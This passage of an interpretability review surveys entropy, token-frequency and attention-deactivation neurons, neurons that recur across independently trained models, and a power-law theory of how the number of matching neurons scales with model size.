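The researchers also explained how a neuron with large weights can have so little direct effect. They used singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in the residual stream and ranks them by how strongly each affects the logits. GPT-2 small has 768 of these directions, and the strength drops sharply to almost zero around the 755th. Stolfo and colleagues call the last dozen an effective null space. Anything a neuron adds there makes the residual stream longer but hardly changes the logits before the rescaling. The output weights of all six entropy neurons lay almost entirely in this space.

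They found neurons of the same kind in GPT-2 medium, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout may partly explain the difference, since a version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space than an otherwise identical version trained without it.

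Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2. They replaced its variable scale with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model further after each change. In the original GPT-2 medium, replacing the activations of the top three entropy neurons with their averages made predictions worse. In the version without LayerNorm, it had no effect. The further training explained part of this change, since the effect also shrank in a control model that kept LayerNorm, but it disappeared completely only when LayerNorm was removed. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. The researchers suspected that the loss of the entropy neurons was not the only cause.

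In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They selected at most 0.2% of last-layer neurons, based on how much each neuron's effect varies across the vocabulary and the share of its output weights that lies in the null space. The selected neurons had larger output weights than other neurons in GPT-2 but smaller ones in Llama-3-8B. Large output weights can therefore help identify entropy neurons in some models, but a neuron doesn't need them to play that role.

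They also tested whether the entropy neurons affect copying from the prompt. Their prompts stated something false, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then repeated the sentence without its last word. A model could complete it with the word from the prompt, the answer it had learned in training, or something else. Replacing the entropy neurons' activations with their averages changed the type of answer in only 0.1 to 1% of cases. In every model, this was still a larger effect than for at least 91% of random sets of neurons.

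When Llama-3-8B had given some other answer, it switched to copying in 6.2% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random sets of neurons. In Mistral-7B, none of these other answers switched, but 2.2% of the answers based on training did, compared with 0.6% for random sets. The researchers concluded that entropy neurons inhibit copying. The small and uneven effects suggest that inhibiting copying is a minor consequence of these neurons' role and varies between models.

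Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama and Mistral models before and after the additional training that turns them into assistants. The two versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so the researchers concluded that these neurons do not explain why the versions differ in confidence. The comparison was of weights, so the same neurons could still fire differently after the additional training. It also does not show that independent training runs produce the same neurons, since each assistant began as a copy of the earlier model.

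### Neurons that follow token frequency

A model can also become less confident by moving its predictions toward the overall frequency of each token. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia-410M's higher-entropy predictions were closer to these frequencies. They then looked for neurons that shift each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, and called them token-frequency neurons.

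Suppose such a neuron adds 0.1 times the natural logarithm of each token's frequency to that token's logit. If one token makes up 1 in 100 tokens of text and another 1 in 10,000, the logarithms of their frequencies differ by 4.6. The neuron therefore raises the common token's logit by 0.46 relative to the rare one's, which multiplies the ratio of the common token's probability to the rare one's by about 1.6.

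To identify these neurons, the researchers again compared two effects of replacing an activation with its average, this time holding fixed the part of the logits that follows token frequency. In Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT-2 small, they found neurons whose effect on predictions comes substantially through this part. One neuron in Pythia-410M has output weights that favour rare tokens over common ones, yet higher activations move the predictions closer to the overall token frequencies. This is possible because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur.

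*Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports that, across a range of models, a small group of neurons has a disproportionate influence on the prediction of rare tokens. According to *Distributed Specialization* (2025), such neurons tend to fire in a coordinated way even though they are not adjacent. They may not be the same neurons as token-frequency neurons, which affect both common and rare tokens.

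### Turning attention heads off

Some neurons affect the output by controlling an attention head, a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each available token a share of its attention, then adds together the information it reads from the tokens, weighted by these shares. The shares always add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to contribute.

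Attention heads often give most of their attention to the first token in the sequence. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that this effectively turns the head off. The first token is the same in every text, so it carries no information about the content, and the head reads very little from it. For the median head in GPT-2 medium, the vector read from this token was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

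Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two words. If 90% of its attention moves to the opening token, each word is left with 5%. The words still contribute equally, but their combined contribution is a tenth as large.

An attention-deactivation neuron turns off a head by increasing its attention to the opening token. To find candidates, the researchers calculated from the weights how much each neuron's output would increase a head's attention to that token. They then tested neuron 3594 in layer 4, which had the highest score in its layer for one head in layer 5. When they removed the neuron's contribution from the input to that head alone, attention to the opening token fell and the head's output grew. The paper gives five more examples of neurons that turn heads off or on.

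These tests show that the neurons have the proposed effect in one GPT-2 medium model. The researchers did not count such neurons in the other seeds or in Pythia, so there is much less evidence that this role recurs than there is for prediction, suppression and entropy neurons.

### The same role without matching activations

Neurons with the same role need not fire together, even within one model. Stolfo and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on texts in which a 100-token passage appeared twice. The model could predict the second occurrence by copying the first, so its entropy there was low. When they capped one entropy neuron at its average activation on the first occurrence, entropy on the second fell by up to a further 70%, so this neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. Capping two other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy. All three act through the same null space, but they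 evidently respond to the repetition differently.

The same can happen between models. One model might have two neurons that suppress years, one in dates and one in citations, while a second model divides these contexts differently among three neurons. The neurons in both models could have nearly identical effects on the vocabulary even though no neuron in one model has activations that closely match those of a neuron in the other.

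Entropy neurons are an example of neurons that share a role across models without matching one to one. Gurnee and colleagues singled out neuron 945 in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model trained at Stanford. In the last layer of OpenAI's original GPT-2 medium, the three strongest entropy neurons that Baroni and colleagues found were 1083, 1108 and 3144. Both groups identified the neurons by their weights and tested them by changing their activations, without needing to know which of the three, if any, fires on the same tokens as neuron 945.

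## When recurring neurons form in training and what removing them does

Most comparisons of neurons use fully trained models, so they don't show when in training two networks develop matching neurons, or whether a network relies on those neurons more than on the rest. Nandan and colleagues studied both questions in the five Stanford copies of GPT-2 small, and Dravid and colleagues studied them in Pythia.

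### Stability after 100,000 steps

At three checkpoints, Nandan and colleagues counted the neurons that passed the test of Gurnee and colleagues at its original threshold of 0.5.

| Training step | Share of neurons that are universal | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.74% | 1,750 |
| 200,000 | 5.56% | 2,050 |
| 300,000 | 5.71% | 2,100 |

By step 100,000, a quarter of the way through the full run, the share of universal neurons had reached 83% of its value at step 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that passed the test for universality at one checkpoint passed it again at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% did. If a random 5 or 6% of neurons passed at each checkpoint, only about 6% of those that passed once would pass again at the next.

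Few of the neurons without a counterpart at step 100,000 had one at step 200,000. At least 1,400 of the 1,750 neurons that were universal at step 100,000 were still universal at step 200,000, so at most about 650 of the 2,050 universal neurons at the later step were new. These came from the roughly 35,000 neurons that had failed the test at step 100,000, so fewer than 2% of those neurons went on to pass.

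Some of this turnover is probably an artefact of the threshold, since a neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost. The amount of text may also matter. For one pair of larger models, Dravid and colleagues repeated their matching with between a thousand and 100 million tokens, and the set of matches became more stable as they used more text. They settled on 10 million tokens, twice as many as Nandan and colleagues used.

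Nandan and colleagues later extended the study to five checkpoints. Universal neurons were again very stable, particularly in the early and deeper layers. Unigram neurons are most common in the early layers. They depend on little besides the current token, so later changes elsewhere in the model may leave them unchanged.

### An early peak in Pythia

The three checkpoints in the table come too late in training to show how the matches formed. Dravid and colleagues started from untrained networks and matched neurons between two seeds of Pythia at five model sizes, partly to check that the power law they had found in model size did not just reflect the amount of training. The table gives the number of mutual nearest neighbours for two of the sizes, with the share of all neurons in brackets.

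| Training step | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 97 (0.3%) | 106 (0.1%) |
| 1,000 | 5,192 (14.1%) | 9,770 (9.9%) |
| 10,000 | 2,905 (7.9%) | 3,787 (3.9%) |
| End of training | 3,156 (8.6%) | 5,178 (5.3%) |

Both models had far more matches at step 1,000 than at the end of training. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the number fell by 44% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one, then partly recovered. The other three sizes had no early peak. The late recovery resembles the slow rise in GPT-2 after step 100,000, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Researchers could check whether GPT-2 also has an early peak, because Stanford saved hundreds of checkpoints of each model.

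The peak does not quite show that the two networks were most alike, neuron by neuron, at that point, because the matching rule counts mutual pairs regardless of how close the match is. A chain that goes from any neuron to its best match in the other model, then to that neuron's best match, and so on, always ends in a mutual pair, leaving ties aside, because the correlation can only rise or stay the same at each step. In the untrained 160M models, the chains from all 73,728 neurons end in just 97 pairs, or about 760 neurons per pair. If the correlations had been independent random numbers, there would have been about 18,000 pairs.

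The count therefore depends on how many separate groups the neurons fall into, and it can drop while every correlation rises. Take two networks with two neurons each:

| Pair | Earlier correlation | Later correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A1–B1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| A2–B2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A1–B2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| A2–B1 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Networks A and B might have two mutual pairs of neurons earlier in training, A1–B1 and A2–B2. If A2's best match later becomes B1 and B2's becomes A1, only A1–B1 remains a mutual pair. This would happen if all four neurons began to respond partly to the same signal, or if each network developed near-duplicate neurons, as GPT-2 evidently does.

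Many of the matches in Pythia must be fairly loose. Gurnee and colleagues found only about 460 universal neurons in the finished Pythia-160M, so at least about 2,700 of the 3,156 matches at the end of training would fail their stricter test. We would need the correlations of the extra matches at step 1,000, not just their number, to tell whether they were close. We would also need a comparison with rotated layers to tell whether training makes the networks' neuron axes more alike.

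### What might explain the peak

All explanations of the peak are conjecture so far. Dravid and colleagues list how universal neurons emerge during training as a question for future work. Their mathematical account of why neurons match describes how a network should divide its neurons among features. It does not model training, so it predicts neither the peak nor the recovery.

Networks may first learn simple things that are the same for every seed, such as which tokens tend to follow the current one. Neurons that respond to individual tokens would then match easily at first, and become harder to match as each network developed its own way of using context. The outputs of the same family of models give this idea some support, since Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions from different seeds converged sharply before they diverged. The number of matching neurons also rises, falls and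 partly recovers. Like the agreement between predictions, it recovers more in the larger model (by 37% after step 10,000, compared with 9% in the smaller one).

The timing fits this explanation less well. By step 1,000, the predictions were already diverging, yet the number of matches was the highest of the four in the table. Changes in the neurons may lag behind changes in the outputs, or the number of matches may have peaked somewhat earlier and already been falling. Running the automated tests for neuron families on the neurons that match at step 1,000 would test the explanation more directly. If it is right, most of those neurons should be unigram neurons, and many should later stop matching as they begin to respond to context.

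Crowding could produce the same pattern. A network that has learned only a few features can have a separate neuron for many of them. As it learns more, it has to mix features within neurons, and networks trained from different seeds may mix them differently. If so, the neurons that lose their partners should also become less selective between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

Any explanation based on what language models learn first must also explain why three sizes have no peak, since those models presumably learn common tokens first too. Each size also has only one pair of seeds, so these counts don't show how much the results would vary with another pair. This matters most for the 410M model. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the predictions of the finished 410M models and found that seeds 3 and 4, whose loss had spiked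 during training, differed much more from the other seeds than the other seeds did from one another. A pair that included seed 3 or 4 could lose matches because of the spike. But the smaller model has a similar peak, so an unstable run is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Switching recurring neurons off

If recurring neurons are important, removing them should make a model's predictions worse. Nandan and colleagues tested this by ablating neurons, or switching them off, and measuring the effect on cross-entropy loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If ablation cuts this probability from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss rises by 0.69.

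Removing universal neurons greatly increased the loss, while removing non-universal neurons increased it only slightly. Most of the increase came from the first layer.

A fair comparison removes equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons from the same layers. Removing each group in full would be unfair because universal neurons make up only about 5% of the model's neurons. The comparison also needs several random samples of non-universal neurons, since a single sample may happen to contain unusually important or unimportant ones.

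Dravid and colleagues used a control of this kind in Pythia-160M. They removed 2,672 Rosetta Neurons, or 7.2% of the model's 36,864 neurons. As the control, they removed the same number of other neurons from each layer, drawing this sample five times. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Removing the Rosetta Neurons sharply degraded the model, and the researchers concluded that these neurons are functionally important.

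The finding that removing recurring neurons does serious damage seems fairly secure, because the two experiments used different model families and different definitions of a recurring neuron. It is much less clear whether the damage has anything to do with the neurons' recurrence.

### Why the damage is hard to interpret

Every later layer reads what the first layer adds to the residual stream, so an error there can spread through the whole model. The first layer also contains many unigram neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues think extend the token embeddings. If so, removing these neurons takes away some of the model's information about which words are in its input. That would explain why the damage in GPT-2 was concentrated in the first layer, and we could then infer little from the damage about universal neurons in the other eleven layers.

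Layer-matched controls rule out one version of this problem, in which removing recurring neurons does more damage only because more of them are in important layers. They do not show which layers the damage comes from. Dravid and colleagues found Rosetta Neurons throughout the Pythia models, though some models, such as the 6.9B, had more in the early layers. Most of the damage in Pythia-160M could still come from its first layer, as in GPT-2. Removing the neurons one layer at a time, with a control for each layer, would show whether it does.

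Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Removing any set of neurons with large weights might do more damage than removing a random set, whether or not the neurons recur.

The large weights of universal neurons are a confound if the question is whether recurrence is itself a sign of importance. Testing that requires a control group of non-recurring neurons with equally large weights. If the question is only whether universal neurons matter to the model, their large weights can be treated as part of the reason they do.

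Ablation usually sets a neuron's activation to zero, which is not always a neutral value. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, roughly the shape typical of non-universal neurons. After GELU, its average activation is 0.28. Setting it to zero removes this constant contribution as well as the information carried by its variation, and later layers may depend on the constant. A neuron that has an activation of 3 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest averages only 0.03, so zero is close to its usual state.

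Many universal neurons are of this second, mostly silent kind. For these, zero-ablation should, if anything, exaggerate the damage from removing the control neurons, so it cannot explain why removing the universal ones did more damage. The bias could go the other way for universal neurons that are active on most tokens, as some position neurons may be. Replacing each activation with its average, as Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy neurons, would remove the constant shift for both universal and control neurons.

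Near-duplicates also make the comparison uneven. Universal neurons often have near-copies that are universal too, so removing all of them at once can eliminate a function completely. Removing a random sample of other neurons is more likely to leave something that does a similar job. The damage from removing 2,672 neurons together may therefore differ from the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

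Removing just a few neurons might cause nearly all the damage. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that many open-weight transformers contain a very small set of "keystone neurons", which are highly active across many kinds of task and whose removal makes the model collapse. It is not known whether these neurons recur between seeds, but some universal neurons look like candidates for keystone neurons. The 105 near-duplicates that respond to the opening marker are active in every text, and attention heads rely on the opening token when no other token is useful.

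If a few such neurons were among those removed, the group would look important even if the rest contributed little. Five control samples could easily miss a comparable neuron outside the group. In the Pythia experiment, each sample contained about 8% of the non-Rosetta neurons, so there was about a two in three chance that all five would miss any particular one. Removing random halves of the Rosetta population would help to distinguish the two cases. If the damage is widely shared, removing either half should cause a similar amount, but if it comes from one or two neurons, the result should depend heavily on whether the removed half contains them.

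## How the number of recurring neurons changes with model size

Gurnee and colleagues left open whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow. Researchers could compare existing models from different families instead of training large models from several seeds, but different families often split the same text into different tokens. The number of correlations to calculate also grows with the square of the number of neurons.

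Dravid and colleagues found ways around these problems and counted matching neurons in models of many sizes:

| | Families | Parameters | Neurons per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Pythia, GPT-2, OPT, Qwen2.5 | about 100 million to 30 billion | 40,000 to 2 million |
| Vision | OpenCLIP, DINOv2, Pixio, each matched with image generators | about 80 million to 5 billion | 40,000 to 600,000 |

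Each measurement is the number of mutual nearest neighbours between the neurons of two models of about the same size from different families, such as OPT-13B and Qwen2.5-14B. Two models with 2 million neurons each have 4 trillion possible neuron pairs. Matching the largest language models took eight GPUs about 24 hours, compared with half an hour for the smallest.

### Lining up different tokens

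To correlate neurons across two models, Dravid and colleagues needed pairs of activations from the same piece of text. They located the start and end of each model's tokens in the text's bytes and kept only the boundaries that both models share. They then averaged each neuron's activations over the tokens in each resulting span.

Suppose one model splits "the neurons" into "the", "neur" and "ons", and another splits it into "the", "ne" and "urons". Both splits have a boundary after "the" and at the end, so the aligned text has two spans, "the" and "neurons". If a neuron in the first model has activations of 0, 4 and 2 on its three tokens, its average activations over the two spans are 0 and 3.

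The averaging loses some detail, so it may hide some differences between neurons. For example, a neuron that fires only on the second piece of a two-piece word looks the same after alignment as one that fires half as strongly on both pieces. The averaged spans get longer as the two sets of tokens differ more.

For the vision models, the researchers generated 50,000 pictures with one-step diffusion models, spread evenly over the ImageNet classes, and ran them through the other models. To check whether generated pictures give different results from photographs, they matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2 on both. The generated pictures produced about 93% as many matches as photographs. The overlap (the number of matches in both sets divided by the number in either) was roughly 0.8, so about 86% of the matches from photographs also appeared with generated pictures.

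### More matches, but a smaller share

In both language and vision models, the number of matches R grew with the number of neurons x (the average of the two models) roughly as a power law:

R = c · x^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families, while the constant c varied more. An exponent of 1 would mean that the number of matches grows in proportion to the number of neurons. With a smaller exponent, larger models have more matches, but these make up a smaller share of their neurons. This is the effect of a tenfold increase in neurons:

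| Exponent | Number of matches | Matches as a share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% of the earlier share |
| 0.68 | 4.8 times as many | 48% of the earlier share |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged |

At an exponent of 0.68, the share of neurons with matches roughly halves with every tenfold increase in the number of neurons. This leads to a large drop over the range of language models in the study. If 7% of neurons have matches between two models with 37,000 neurons each, only 1 to 2%, or about 20,000 to 40,000 neurons, would have matches between two models with 2 million each.

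The power laws fit the counts closely, with R² values (the share of variation that the fit explains) of around 0.99. This is limited evidence for a power law, because each curve has few points. The Pythia and GPT-2 curve seems to have three, and almost any steady increase through three points looks like a straight line on logarithmic axes. The similar exponents across model families trained on different data and for different tasks are better evidence.

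The researchers also did a stricter count, keeping only neurons that had a match in each of two other families, such as OPT neurons that matched both a Pythia neuron and a GPT-2 neuron. This left fewer neurons, but their number still grew as a power law with an exponent below 1. The trend also remained when they relaxed the matching rule so that each neuron only had to be among the other's top few matches.

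### Untrained networks and shuffled inputs

A larger model has more candidates for a match, so the matching rule could produce the growth by itself. To test this, Dravid and colleagues matched untrained networks of different sizes, using three random seeds, and found few matches and no consistent growth with size. They also took trained models and shuffled the activations of one of them, so that each neuron kept its usual range of activations but those activations no longer lined up with the right pieces of text. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, again with no power law.

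Both tests are strong evidence against the matching rule itself producing the trend. They are less useful for judging how closely the matched neurons resemble each other. Two neurons could be mutual nearest neighbours merely because both respond weakly to a signal that many neurons share, such as how common a token is. Shuffling the text destroys that signal along with any closer resemblance, so such pairs would count as matches in the experiment but disappear from the control.

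The rotated layers that Gurnee and colleagues used as a baseline would be a better control for this because they keep the shared signal. Requiring each match to also beat that baseline would show whether the exponent stays the same.

### Two percentages for Pythia-160M

By the test of Gurnee and colleagues, 1.26% of the neurons in Pythia-160M are universal. Dravid and colleagues matched two seeds of the same model and found 3,156 Rosetta Neurons among its 36,864 neurons, or 8.6%. Both studies used text from the Pile, and both compared runs that differed in their seeds, so most of the nearly sevenfold difference probably comes from the rules. Three invented neurons show how the rules diverge:

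| Neuron | Best correlation | Rotated baseline | Excess | Mutual nearest neighbour? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | yes | Rosetta only |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 | no | universal only |
| R | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | yes | both |

Neuron P has a rather weak match that happens to be mutual, and the same must be true of many neurons in Pythia-160M. Neuron Q has a close counterpart, but a near-duplicate of Q matches that counterpart slightly better, so Q's match is not mutual. The 3,156 Rosetta Neurons therefore don't necessarily include all of the roughly 460 universal ones.

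The excess-correlation test is also stricter because it averages over several other models, while the 8.6% comes from a single pair of seeds.

The share of neurons that count as recurring depends on how close a match is required, so neither percentage is the true share. The 1.26% is more useful for someone who wants to reuse an explanation of a neuron in another model, because it includes only fairly close matches. The larger figure is better for tracking the trend across model sizes, because it includes enough matches to count even in small models.

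The number of Rosetta pairs fell surprisingly little when the two models came from different families. Dravid and colleagues found 2,672 pairs between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small, which have the same number of neurons. That is only 15% fewer than between two Pythia models trained from different seeds. As Gurnee and colleagues assumed, models that differ only in their seeds share more neurons than models with larger differences, but a change of seed alone seems to prevent most of the matches that are lost. The matches between families may still involve different neurons, and they may be weaker.

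### Are universal neurons rarer in larger models?

Larger models have more recurring neurons, as measured by mutual nearest neighbours, but these neurons make up a smaller share of the total. The comparison of Pythia seeds suggests the same pattern. The end-of-training counts for the 160M and 410M models correspond to a power-law exponent of 0.50, though two sizes are not enough to establish a power law.

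The GPT-2 results that prompted the question fit this pattern less well. GPT-2 medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small, so an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 would predict 1.6 to 2 times as many universal neurons, or about 2,500 to 3,000. It has 1,253, so size can explain only part of the fall in the share of neurons that are universal.

GPT-2 small may simply be unusual. Gurnee and colleagues found that the distribution of excess correlations was almost identical in GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, but different in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small's neurons also had more similar weights to one another than neurons in the other two models did. This could inflate its figure for universal neurons, because near-duplicates can all count as universal.

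No one has tested whether universal neurons in the stricter sense become rarer as models get larger. Van der Wal and colleagues released extra Pythia runs at five model sizes, so researchers could apply the excess-correlation test to all of them without training new models.

### A budget for clean neurons

Dravid and colleagues also offer a mathematical theory of why the number of matches grows as a power law. It assumes a network has limited capacity for giving features their own neurons. Under this assumption, the most important features each get a neuron nearly to themselves, while the rest share neurons. The nearly dedicated neurons should have counterparts in other networks trained on similar data.

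Take a network with N neurons and more than N features, and rank the features by importance, meaning how much the network's loss falls when it represents a feature cleanly. The theory assumes that the importance of the feature at rank r is

wᵣ = C · r^(−β), with β greater than 1

If β is 1.5, for example, the 100th feature is a thousandth as important as the first.

Each feature also has an isolation score, sᵣ. This is the variance that the feature contributes to its cleanest neuron, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron, including a fixed amount of noise. A score of 4 means that the feature accounts for four fifths of the neuron's variance. The theory then supposes that the network chooses the scores to maximise

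w₁ log(1 + s₁) + w₂ log(1 + s₂) + w₃ log(1 + s₃) + …

subject to a budget:

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … ≤ κN

where κ is a constant.

The logarithm comes from treating a neuron as a noisy measurement of its feature. If the feature has a variance of 1 before the measurement, it has a variance of 1/(1 + s) afterwards. Raising s from 0 to 1 halves the variance, raising it to 3 halves the variance again, and the next halving requires raising it to 7. Each halving is worth the same to the network but requires twice as large an increase in isolation as the one before, so it makes sense to isolate several features fairly well before perfecting any one of them.

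The total variance budget grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, N, because normalisation limits the average variance per neuron. The fixed noise prevents the network from achieving unlimited isolation with a tiny amount of variance.

To find the best allocation, consider the benefit of giving a feature slightly more isolation, which is wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ). This must be the same for all features that get any isolation at all. If it were higher for one feature than for another, the network could do better by moving some isolation from the second to the first. Call the common value λ, so that 1 + sᵣ = wᵣ/λ. At some rank r₀ the isolation runs out and s is zero, which means that λ = C · r₀^(−β). Substituting this gives

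sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features up to rank r₀, and zero for the rest.

The budget determines r₀. Adding up the scores gives roughly

r₀^β · (1 + 1/2^β + 1/3^β + …) − r₀ = κN

When β is greater than 1, the sum in brackets approaches a constant as the number of terms increases, and r₀^β grows faster than r₀. For large networks, r₀^β is therefore proportional to N, so r₀ is proportional to N^(1/β).

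Finally, we assume that a feature produces a match between networks if its isolation is above some threshold τ. Solving (r₀/r)^β − 1 = τ for r shows that these are the features up to rank r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β), a fixed fraction of r₀. The number of matches is therefore also proportional to N^(1/β), so it grows more slowly than the number of neurons because β is greater than 1.

For example, let β be 1.5 and r₀ be 1,000, and then make the network about eight times larger. The cutoff r₀ rises by a factor of 8^(1/1.5) = 4, to 4,000, and the isolation scores change as follows:

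| Rank of feature | Isolation before | Isolation after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 | 7,999 |
| 100 | 31 | 252 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 22 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, the number of matching features quadruples, from about 630 to about 2,520. The number of neurons grows eightfold, so the share with a match halves.

### From isolation to correlation

A short calculation connects the correlations measured in the experiments to the isolation used in the theory. After rescaling, which does not affect correlation, the cleanest neurons for the same feature z in two networks have activations z + e and z + e′, where e and e′ are everything else that affects each neuron. If z has a variance of 1 and both neurons have isolation s, then e and e′ each have a variance of 1/s.

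Suppose the two networks mix their other features independently, so that e and e′ are uncorrelated with each other and with z. The covariance of the two activations is then just the variance of z, which is 1, and each activation has a variance of 1 + 1/s. The correlation is

1 / (1 + 1/s) = s / (1 + s)

Two neurons with an isolation of 1 have a correlation of 0.5, and two with an isolation of 4 have a correlation of 0.8. In each case, the correlation equals the share of each neuron's variance that the common feature explains.

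### How much of the theory the data test

The counts agree with the theory's prediction that the number of matches grows as a power law with an exponent below 1. But this is a fairly weak test, because nobody has measured β independently. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2, and the theory could have fit any other exponent between 0 and 1 equally well. The theory also predicts a power law because it assumes that importance follows one.

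The theory also assumes that independently trained networks have the same list of features in roughly the same order of importance, that the features vary independently of one another, and that training finds something close to the best allocation. These assumptions are untested in these models. Dravid and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived the allocation from how networks learn.

Some outside evidence supports the assumption that features outnumber neurons even in large models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, analysed four families of open language models and concluded that all of them show strong superposition, in which the network represents every feature but the features overlap. In their account, loss under strong superposition falls with model size at much the same rate for a wide range of feature frequencies. If that is right,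 researchers can infer little from a model's loss curve about how steeply the importance of its features declines, and would need another way to estimate β.

Dravid and colleagues also simulated activations for pairs of artificial networks with up to about 131,000 neurons. They assigned the neurons isolation scores from the theory and applied their usual matching rule. The number of matches grew at very nearly the predicted rate for six values of β between 1.5 and 3. This is a useful check that a rule with no minimum correlation can behave like a threshold on isolation. Because the simulation took the distribution of isolation from the theory, it doesn't test whether trained networks have that distribution. The agreement was also partly built in, because only features with some isolation received a neuron of their own, and the number of those features already grows as N^(1/β).

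Earlier work on Pythia gives mixed support to the idea that larger models also represent less important features cleanly. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested how well small groups of neurons predict particular features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some features, such as facts about people, had a single neuron that predicted them well only in the larger models, which fits this idea. Others, such as parts of speech, were about equally concentrated at every model size.

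For some simple features of the text, the smallest models had the most dedicated neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* attributes this to larger models' ability to split a coarse feature into finer ones. Where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals, a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, shouting and constants in computer code. The theory doesn't account for this because it assumes that the features stay the same as the network grows. If two large networks split a feature differently, they could lack matching neurons for it even though two small networks have them.

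### Matched neurons become more selective

The theory also predicts that only matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, which Dravid and colleagues call the Neuron Polarization Effect. In the example above, a larger network isolates its top features far more cleanly, while a growing number of lower-ranked features are not isolated at all. With an exponent of 0.68, the average isolation of matched features would roughly double for every tenfold increase in neurons.

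Nobody can measure isolation directly in a real network, so the researchers used three substitutes:

| Measure | Models | Neurons with a match | Other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly output weights favour a few tokens (excess kurtosis) | Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 | rises with size | stays low |
| Share of neurons that GPT-5.4 judges to respond to one visual feature | OpenCLIP, DINOv2, diffusion models | rises | falls |
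| How much a neuron's pre-activation depends on rare, extreme values (excess kurtosis) | Pythia, OpenCLIP | rises | stays flat or falls slightly |

Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so it is zero for a normal distribution. For the visual judgement, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that activated each neuron most strongly, with maps of where the neuron fired. They tested five groups of 100 matched neurons and five groups of 100 others at each model size. Showing fewer or more pictures changed the percentages but not the gap between matched and other neurons.

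All three measures moved in the predicted direction, but none is in units comparable with isolation, so they cannot test how fast selectivity should rise. The results could also have a less interesting explanation, a selection effect. Suppose the most selective neurons are the most likely to match, and the overall spread of selectivity is the same in small and large models. Because the matched share shrinks with model size, the average selectivity of matched neurons would rise even though no neuron had become more selective.

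This effect could be large. If selectivity followed a normal distribution, the top 7% of neurons would average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 2% would average 2.4. The average for the remaining neurons would also rise slightly. The effect therefore cannot explain why the other neurons in the vision models became less selective, as judged by GPT-5.4, so the evidence for a real separation is stronger in the vision models than in the language models. Comparing the same top percentage of neurons at every model size would show whether the separation is real.

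A falling or flat trend among unmatched neurons would help explain why Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found that none of the newer vision models they tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, they tested how well people could predict the behaviour of 767 randomly chosen units from nine models. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time for every model.

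Most units in a random sample will have no counterpart, so improvement in a small matched group would barely affect the average. The comparison is loose, however, because the largest model that Zimmermann and colleagues tested had 89 million parameters, about the size at which the vision curves in the scaling study begin.

### A shift towards code and mathematics

If larger models have clean neurons for less important features, some of their additional matches should involve specialised kinds of text. For each Rosetta Neuron from the comparison of Pythia with OPT, Dravid and colleagues found the 20 passages that activated it most strongly. They sorted these passages by source into code, mathematics, formal or scientific text, general prose and conversation. To score each category, they divided its share of the passages by its share of all tokens. Code makes up 12% of the tokens, so if 18%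 of the top passages were code, its score would be 1.5.

As Pythia models grew, the scores for code and mathematics rose, and those for general prose and conversation fell. Qwen2.5 showed the same shift. Random samples of 1,000 neurons without a match showed no such consistent change. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture and amount of text, so the larger ones had not seen more code.

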